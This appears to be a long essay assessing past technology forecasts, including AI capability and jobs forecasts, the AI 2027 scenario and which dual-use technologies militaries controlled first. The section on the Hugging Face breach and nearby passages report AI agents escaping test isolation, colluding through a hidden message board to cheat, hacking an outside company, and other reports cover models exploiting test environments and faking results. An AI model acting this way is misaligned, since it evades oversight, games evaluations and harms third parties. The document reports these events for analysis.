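J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each run the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency, made the best-known early forecast of computer networks. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) claimed that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. According to the blog post *Licklider, Taylor, Herbert* (2019), they allowed at least two years for the first interactive network to reach a significant level of experimental activity, and thought that operational systems might reach "critical size" in six years.

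The two-year forecast was good. The agency's network, ARPANET, made its first connection in 1969 and was in regular experimental use soon afterwards. The six-year forecast is hard to score because "critical size" is vague. By 1974 the network linked dozens of research sites, which might be enough. If "critical size" means use by ordinary people, the forecast was about 20 years too early.

Licklider and Taylor also described the uses of networks well. In passages reprinted by Gizmodo, they expected online communities whose members would live far apart. They also imagined OLIVER, a computerised personal assistant that would keep notes on what its owner read, what he bought and where he bought it, and would know who his friends were. History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* considers this one of the clearest early descriptions of such an assistant.

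Their social forecasts were thinner and mostly cheerful. People would be happier online, they thought, because they would choose their companions by shared interests and not by who happened to live nearby. Their one serious worry was access. If only a favoured few could get online, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity, and if everybody could, the benefit might be beyond measure. This is a conditional forecast, and quite a good one. (They also wrote, apparently as a joke, that unemployment would disappear for ever because everyone would be busy debugging the network's software.)

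Licklider and Taylor didn't foresee that companies would want OLIVER's notes for themselves. They described the data that online advertising now depends on, but assumed it would serve the person it was about. They also didn't mention junk mail, identity theft, or criminals who lock up a hospital's computers for ransom. People in 1968 already had the concepts needed to predict these problems, each of which requires only a network, a large public and somebody who wants money. But predicting them would have required thinking about users other than researchers who trusted each other.

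The effect of computers on jobs received far more public attention. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The memorandum covered revolutions in weapons and human rights, but mainly "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. In the passage that the journal Modern Age reprints, the committee expected almost unlimited productive capacity that would require "progressively less human labor". Since wages could then no longer distribute what the machines made, the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

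Over the next five years, the number of Americans in work rose from about 69 million to 78 million, and unemployment fell from about 5% to 3.5%. Factory employment did eventually shrink, from about 19 million in the late 1970s to under 13 million, but part of that fall was caused by competition from foreign workers, which the committee had not anticipated. Because the committee's forecast had no deadline, it could always be defended as early rather than wrong.

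The committee correctly predicted that computers would run machines, but it wrongly assumed that the total amount of work was more or less fixed, so that any task a machine took over would leave less for people. Cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things, which other people had to make. Herbert Simon, whose theorem about public forecasts appeared earlier, did better with a simple economic argument than the more dramatic forecast did, as someone had with cheap electricity. He wrote in 1966 that automation was a "bogeyman" and that the world's economic problems for the next generation would be problems of scarcity.

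That argument may not carry over to strong AI. Factory workers displaced in 1964 could move to work that machines couldn't do, but strong AI by definition could do nearly all cognitive work.

### Studies that count hits and misses

Individual cases can show how forecasts fail, but not how often. Several researchers have tried to measure the failure rate by collecting old forecasts and checking them.

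In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. The list included home computers and two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the items. An innovation counted as a hit only if it had arrived on time.

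The panel judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts correct. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, at least 80 should have been correct, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. About 80% of their forecasts on computing and communication were correct, but every other field scored below 50%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing. Chips kept getting cheaper and faster, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what would become affordable.

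Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked forecasts from published documents against whether and when the predicted events happened. They tested nine features of the forecasts, and only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Surveys of experts produced the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened, but the dates were less accurate. Experts may therefore be better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when it will.

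The most encouraging result comes from the military. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment armies would have by 2020. Expert assessors rated each forecast against public information, and overall accuracy was high by several measures. Forecasts about collecting and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, which plans its work using forecasts like these, so it would be good to see outsiders repeat the exercise. However, their split between information and physical effects matches Albright's, even though they used different forecasts and judges.

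Science fiction writers have done less well. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research firm Arb scored more than 450 predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. About 44% of the predictions that were clear enough to judge were right.

These percentages don't establish that long-range forecasts come true about half the time. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too imprecise to check, and few came with probabilities. In most cases there was also no simple method to compare them with, such as assuming that nothing would change. Without such a comparison, a hit rate is a poor measure of skill. Someone who names the exact year of an unlikely invention and is right one time in ten may know far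 more than someone who scores 100% by forecasting only that computers will get cheaper.

A newer study avoids most of these problems. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in each subject were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise therefore helped with Kennedy's question, even decades ahead, but nobody could have known which questions it would help with until the forecasts were scored.

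Apart from Tetlock and his colleagues, these researchers mainly tested forecasts of what technology would be able to do. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of home computers counts as correct whether or not they foresaw how these would affect shops, newspapers or friendships. The good scores for computing are therefore mildly encouraging for forecasts of the abilities of AI systems. To judge forecasts about wages or the balance of power, we have to rely mostly on individual cases, which are easy to choose badly.

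### Remembering the hits

People tend to remember successful predictions. Suppose that in 1945 a hundred people had each guessed the year of the first Soviet bomb, with their guesses spread evenly over the next 20 years. Five would have picked 1949, the correct year, without knowing anything, and those five would be remembered. Franck and his colleagues gave sound reasons for their estimate, which makes it somewhat less likely that they were just lucky, but many other documents from 1945 also gave reasons and are no longer read.

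More than half a century after Licklider and Taylor made their claim about face-to-face communication, companies still fly their staff across the world for important meetings. Even so, an article reposted by the Living Library, a site that collects writing on technology and government, calls the claim "downright clairvoyant". Readers are impressed because they already know about email and video calls and read them into the claim.

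Vague forecasts benefit most from lenient grading, especially when forecasters grade themselves. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and judged 86% correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to grade the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, which made up most of the same set. Only 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

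Very silly predictions also become famous, and critics then treat them as typical of their time. This happened to Strauss's prediction, although a former member of his commission, quoted by the NRC historian Wellock, said that hardly anyone took it seriously. A collection of famous forecasts will therefore include too many great successes and failures, and too few of the dull, roughly correct forecasts that a ministry could have used.

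### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a correct forecast is useful only if it comes while people can still act on it. David Collingridge (1980) argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that this rarely happens. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, factories, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

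Email was easier to change before junk mail became a serious problem than afterward. In the 1970s a few dozen engineers could have required proof of who had sent each message, but they saw little reason to, since most users were colleagues. In 1978 a salesman sent an advertisement to several hundred people on ARPANET. It annoyed them, but there was little sign that junk mail would become an industry. By the time it became a serious problem in the 1990s, millions of people were using a system that did not check the sender's identity. Engineers have since added checks, but this took years because the checks had to work with the systems already in use.

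Nuclear weapons fit much less well. Frisch and Peierls described the main dangers before anyone had separated a usable amount of uranium-235, and Franck and his colleagues predicted the arms race before the first test. Officials had this information when the technology was still young and few people controlled it, but they went ahead because they were at war and feared a German bomb, and later a Soviet one. Secrecy also kept the warnings from most of the people who might have objected. The Franck Report existed in six copies, and officials inked out some of its sentences. So knowing the effects early is not enough if the people who know have strong reasons to continue or the people who would object never find out.

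The other half of the dilemma is too pessimistic about nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated test bans and limits on proliferation when the weapons were decades old, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. This took much time and effort, as Collingridge would have expected, and nobody has abolished the weapons.

The Triple Revolution memorandum is a warning about the opposite mistake. Its authors spoke up early, as people who worry about Collingridge's dilemma might wish, but they were wrong about the next several decades. A government that had reorganised the economy around the imminent end of paid work would have solved a problem it didn't have. (A guaranteed income may be a good idea for other reasons.)

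Because forecasts of social effects are often wrong, Collingridge advised decision-makers to worry less about predicting them and more about keeping their decisions easy to reverse. He thought they should watch for signs of error and prefer options that they can adjust later, even if those options are somewhat less efficient. A government could follow this advice by trying out a new system in one office while keeping the staff who know how to do the work without it. The advice would be harder to follow in an arms race, where each side fears that the other will use any pause to get ahead.

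## How have forecasts about AI and its effects fared so far?

Most of the old forecasts about nuclear energy and computers didn't include probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Forecasts about AI are easier to grade because, since about 2021, researchers have asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts with deadlines, many of which have passed. Most of these people underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, although the best-known published scenario overestimated it. There is much less evidence about how well people have forecast AI's social effects.

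### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers usually use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a new law a 90% chance of passing. If it passes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it fails, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by admitting total ignorance.

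A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Over many questions, though, overconfidence leads to a worse average score. If events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% will average 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. One who always says 90% will average a worse 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, despite being on the right side of 50% for 60% of the questions.

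Some recent results use a different scale, the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% scores 50% on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100%. Converting Brier scores to the index doesn't change how forecasters rank.

### What AI systems would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute has since graded the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

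The forecasters' worst miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores for those forecasts are about 0.84 and 0.95.

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error, because the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

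Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend line.

Other exercises found the same bias. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of scores on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores were at the far high end of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

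The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, during 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. The percentages may exaggerate the progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

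The panel's forecast from the following spring began to look cautious within weeks. Panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That was slightly short of the median expert's figure, with more than seven months of the year left.

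People who follow AI closely have done better. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the institute's experts did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the readers' median forecast was close to the actual result on most tests of AI ability.

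| Question | Forecast | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Reached | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4%, 9.3% | Reached | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25%, 7.2% | Reached | Forecasting Research Institute |
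| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5%, 20.1% | Reached | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
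| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |

In the first four rows, the forecast is the probability people gave to the result that occurred, and in the others it is the median predicted score.

A correct forecast of a test score is less useful if the test is flawed. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, ranging from 2% of one mathematics set to 42% of another.

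### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The project included many numbers so that people could check the scenario. It did the first check itself, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that progress on the measurable items had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, ten months of predicted progress would take more than fifteen months.

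Some of the scenario's forecasts were too high and others too low. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now think the gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

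The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 separate predictions concerned computing power, so the 65% is an average of category averages. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. In July 2026 the overall estimate rose to between 70% and 90%, but some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, had also been dropped from the set. The new figure is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

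Averages can mislead readers. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant took a grade of 80% to mean that AI companies' revenue was behind the scenario. Someone explained in reply that the 80% combined revenue, which was ahead, with company valuations, which had been behind.

Like Kurzweil, these forecasters graded their own work, but they published their spreadsheet and concluded that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Other enthusiasts were further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and grades it mostly false.

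The same post lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Less than 11 months after McLau's deadline, Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. He made it with a rival company's model. If the proof stands, McLau was wrong about the date and the company but much closer to the truth than one would expect from the superforecasters' record on the Olympiad.

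### What AI would do to jobs

A famous failed forecast about AI and work came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

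By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Yet hospitals offered a record number of training posts for radiologists that year, and radiologists' pay was much higher than a decade earlier. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His forecast combined a claim about machines with a claim about doctors. The first was too early but reasonable, since some tools do match radiologists at spotting particular conditions. The second also depended on reading images being most of the job, hospitals being legally allowed to let a machine do it alone, and the number of scans staying fixed. None of these was true. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors can order more of them.

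In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford made the most widely quoted estimate of jobs at risk from automation. With the help of machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to score all 702 occupations in their data, based on nine features such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity each job needs. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

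Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might technically be able to do and expressly declined to forecast how many jobs would disappear, but newspapers dropped that qualification. The growth in US payroll jobs, from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, therefore doesn't show that their estimate was wrong. Other economists did dispute the technical estimate. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn examined the separate tasks within each job and found a lower share at high risk, about 9%.

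Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations may turn out to be the more serious error. They gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable, but software developers and writers only about 4%. Language models can now write prose and software, and much of the current argument about AI and jobs concerns young programmers.

That argument took its present form in August 2025, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study of records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They compared workers of different ages in the same firms. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs.

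Other economists found very little effect on work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on either of more than a percent or two, even among people who used AI at work. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier computer technologies spread.

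These results can all be correct. Young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they could do badly without moving a national average. American firms may also behave differently from Danish ones.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused the American gap. The rise of remote work is a rival explanation. Beginners learn partly by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Language models can often attempt the same work that people can do from home on a laptop, so both explanations predict worse job prospects for the same young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found the gap when they left out jobs suited to remote work, which is evidence against remote work being the full explanation. High interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may have contributed too, particularly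 at technology companies.

The panel data fit more than one of these accounts. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The share was the same before and after the large shift to working from home, which counts against the simplest version of the remote-work explanation. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panellists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

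### Are the effects harder to foresee?

The AI Digest survey allows a small direct comparison between forecasts of AI test scores and forecasts of AI's effects, because the same people made both for the same date. They forecast the test scores well but underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

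Two questions are too few to establish that AI's effects are generally harder to forecast than its capabilities. The survey also gave people an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, although Epoch AI calculates that with a correct one they would still have guessed no more than about $19 billion. Capabilities can be hard to forecast too, as the institute's experts found when they predicted test scores badly. Still, there are good reasons to expect effects to be harder.

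One company with one good model can quickly settle whether AI can do a task, but an effect on wages requires thousands of employers to buy the system, reorganise work around it and decide what to do with their staff. Each step takes an unknown amount of time. Even forecasters who predict the steps correctly must also guess what would have happened without AI, as the dispute about young workers shows.

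Laws can delay an effect of AI for years or bring it about suddenly. A hospital may have software that reads scans well and still legally need a doctor to take responsibility for the results. If a legislature changed that rule, demand for radiologists might fall quickly without any improvement in the software.

A forecaster can predict a fall in the price of an AI's work exactly and still be wrong about whether the seller's revenue will rise or fall, because revenue also depends on how much more customers use. If the price falls by 90%, revenue halves if customers use five times as much and doubles if they use twenty times as much. In 2025 demand grew so strongly that the three companies' revenue rose almost fivefold, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year.

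Researchers have charted AI test scores for years, but good data on adoption, prices and jobs are scarce. Epoch AI suspects that this scarcity partly explains why forecasts about them have been poorer. If so, forecasting could become somewhat easier as the data improve.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

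Investigators from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later examined the agents' messages. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

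Several people had warned of something like this. *AI 2027* describes an AI that becomes a good hacker through the same training that teaches it to write code and browse the web. To get a better rating in staged demonstrations, it hides evidence that it has failed a task. OpenAI had published a small example in September 2024. During a hacking test of its o1 model, the target program failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured system on the test network and used it to get the answer another way. The Stack quotes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned its way of training models could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident".

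So people had foreseen the kind of event and part of its cause. OpenAI found that in some training runs its models had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environments, which is very close to what the critics had feared. But none of these warnings identified the victim or the date, or described hundreds of separate agents using a store of software packages as a message board, or agents attacking an outside company to learn how a test was scored. The agents' aim was unclear even after the event. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for the test's answers, but investigators found in August that they already had a method of cheating that worked on every task and were mainly trying to trick the automatic scorer into accepting it.

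In AI Digest's survey, readers forecast five AI abilities and underestimated hacking the most. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project still thought it unclear how well AI systems could hack without human help.

We should be careful not to give the critics too much credit. A warning that something "could lead to" an outcome isn't wrong if the outcome never happens, and a warning without a probability or deadline can't get a bad Brier score. *AI 2027* also describes extreme misbehaviour by AI in ordinary use disappearing by late 2025. That passage doesn't cover internal tests, but a reader who relied on it would probably not have been preparing for what happened in July.

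Even a precise forecast might not have helped. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the message board on 27 June, and an internal team had noticed agents using it a month earlier. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the last agents out.

### What forecasters still disagree about

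Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps. In the dominance camp, people expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. In the extinction camp, they expect people to lose control of it. Both camps think that AI will soon do AI research and that progress will then accelerate, so they differ mainly over whether anyone can stay in charge. In the replacement camp, people expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. (One of the four authors, Andrea Miotti, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the taxonomy is useful all the same.)

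The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for something like the third view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and think people can keep control of AI with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

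The AI Futures Project expects slow adoption to matter much less at first, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. It expects that by the time ordinary employers have reorganised to use AI, the systems will be far more capable than the ones they planned for.

Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are somewhere between these positions. On average, the experts give a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their forecasts shifted slightly towards the larger effects, and those of superforecasters shifted more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, steady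 progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as all plausible.

Forecasting records so far give little reason to trust one camp over another. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected them later.

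The breach doesn't settle the matter either. For people who fear a loss of control, a thousand agents secretly cooperating against their testers is close to what they described. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can reply that OpenAI neglected ordinary security. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the agents didn't need the connection they used to reach the outside world. A better test would be whether such breaches continue after companies have isolated their agents properly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. To show a trend, researchers would have to compare that count with the use of agents, which is growing too.

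The speed of AI research is probably the most informative thing to watch. In *AI 2027*, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Evidence on the actual speedup is poor so far. When METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use early-2025 AI tools, the tools slowed them down, whereas Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed. Another randomised trial with current tools would be more informative than further staff surveys. METR (2025) also asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to say in advance what they would conclude from various hypothetical results, which makes unwelcome results harder to explain away afterwards.

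Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that many professions will, like radiology, have impressive tools and steady employment for years. A sharp fall in employment in exposed jobs within two or three years, among experienced workers as well as beginners, would be hard to reconcile with slow adoption. Adoption could also stall because of how models behave. A writer at Semafor argues that nobody will want to use models that decide for themselves to hack companies. If so, less predictable models might spread more slowly even as they became more capable.

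The view that one side will dominate assumes that the leading developer's advantage will grow once AI does the research. So far the leading developers have been closer together than *AI 2027* predicted, which is mild evidence against this view. It can be properly tested only if AI takes over most of the research.

A few sceptics have made dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls *AI 2027* "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The first prediction is still open. The second may already have failed, since 700 agents broke into a company that had nothing to do with their test, but people may disagree about whether that was particularly scary.

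## Which past dual-use technologies reached militaries first?

An army controlled the atomic bomb before any civilian had a use for nuclear energy, and people who expect militaries to have strong AI first often cite this example. Other dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, had different histories. The Wright brothers spent years looking for an army that would buy their aeroplane. Companies invented the integrated circuit, or microchip, but at first sold almost all their chips to the US government.

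The table covers twelve cases. "Control" again means making at least half of the important decisions about a technology. The last column gives the time from when one side, military or civilian, had a working version to when the other did. Historians could dispute several of the dates, because it is often unclear when a prototype becomes a working version.

| Technology | Built first by | Controlled first by | Used first by | Delay before the other side had it |
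|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission (the bomb) | US Army's Manhattan Project, 1945 | US Army | US Army Air Forces | 9 years to civilian grid power |
| Electronic computers (Colossus, ENIAC) | British Post Office engineers, 1944; University of Pennsylvania, 1945 | British codebreakers; US Army | British codebreakers; US Army | 5 to 7 years to commercial computers |
| Long-range rockets and satellites | German army, 1942 (V-2); Soviet missile designers, 1957 (Sputnik) | German army; Soviet state | German army; Soviet state | 5 years from Sputnik to a company's satellite |
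| GPS | US Air Force and contractors, 1978 | US defence department | US armed forces | A few years to civilian receivers, 22 to an undegraded signal |
| ARPANET | The firm BBN, with universities, 1969 | The Pentagon's research agency | University researchers | None for researchers, 6 years to a public network |
| Radar | Christian Hülsmeyer, a German engineer, 1904 | Hülsmeyer | Armed forces, 1930s | About 30 years to military radar |
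| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, 1973 | GCHQ | Unclear | 3 years to public rediscovery |
| Integrated circuit | Texas Instruments, 1958 | Texas Instruments and Fairchild | US Air Force, 1961 | About 3 years to a hearing aid |
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers, 1903 | The Wright brothers | The Wright brothers | Over 5 years to the US Army |
| Transistor | Bell Labs, 1947 | AT&T, its parent company | Telephone engineers, hearing-aid makers and armed forces, about 1952 | Little or none |
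| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Californian university scientists, 1972–73 | The scientists and their civilian funders | University laboratories | 1 or 2 years to a secret Soviet weapons programme |
| Small commercial drones | Parrot, 2010, and DJI, 2013 | Those companies | Hobbyists and photographers | About 4 years to use in war |

The first four rows are the only cases in which military organisations controlled and used a technology before civilians did, and they mostly had outsiders build it. Post Office engineers built Colossus, which helped to break the German high command's ciphers, and a university built ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. The British codebreakers answered to the Foreign Office, as their successor, GCHQ, still does. On the narrow definition, neither organisation belongs to the defence establishment, although the armed forces relied on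 both.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb began as open civilian science. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists soon realised that each split released more neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), the US government responded slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that one such bomb might destroy a whole port, but Roosevelt provided only limited funds. In 1942, after the United States had entered the war, the government decided on a full-scale programme and gave it to the Army Corps of Engineers under General Groves.

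The hardest part was making the explosive. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that suits a bomb, and it is hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest and only about 1% lighter. Nobody knew which method would work in time, so Groves tried several. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, he built one plant that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more easily, and another that bent beams of uranium with magnets, which deflect the lighter atoms more. At Hanford in Washington State, he built reactors to make plutonium, a second possible explosive.

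At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of Oak Ridge alone at $1.19 billion, more than half the total. The first test, on 16 July 1945, used about 13½ pounds of plutonium. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, less than seven years after fission was discovered in the laboratory.

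The Army directed the Manhattan Project, but the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built Hanford for a profit of one dollar. The scientists thought they were racing Germany, which had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942.

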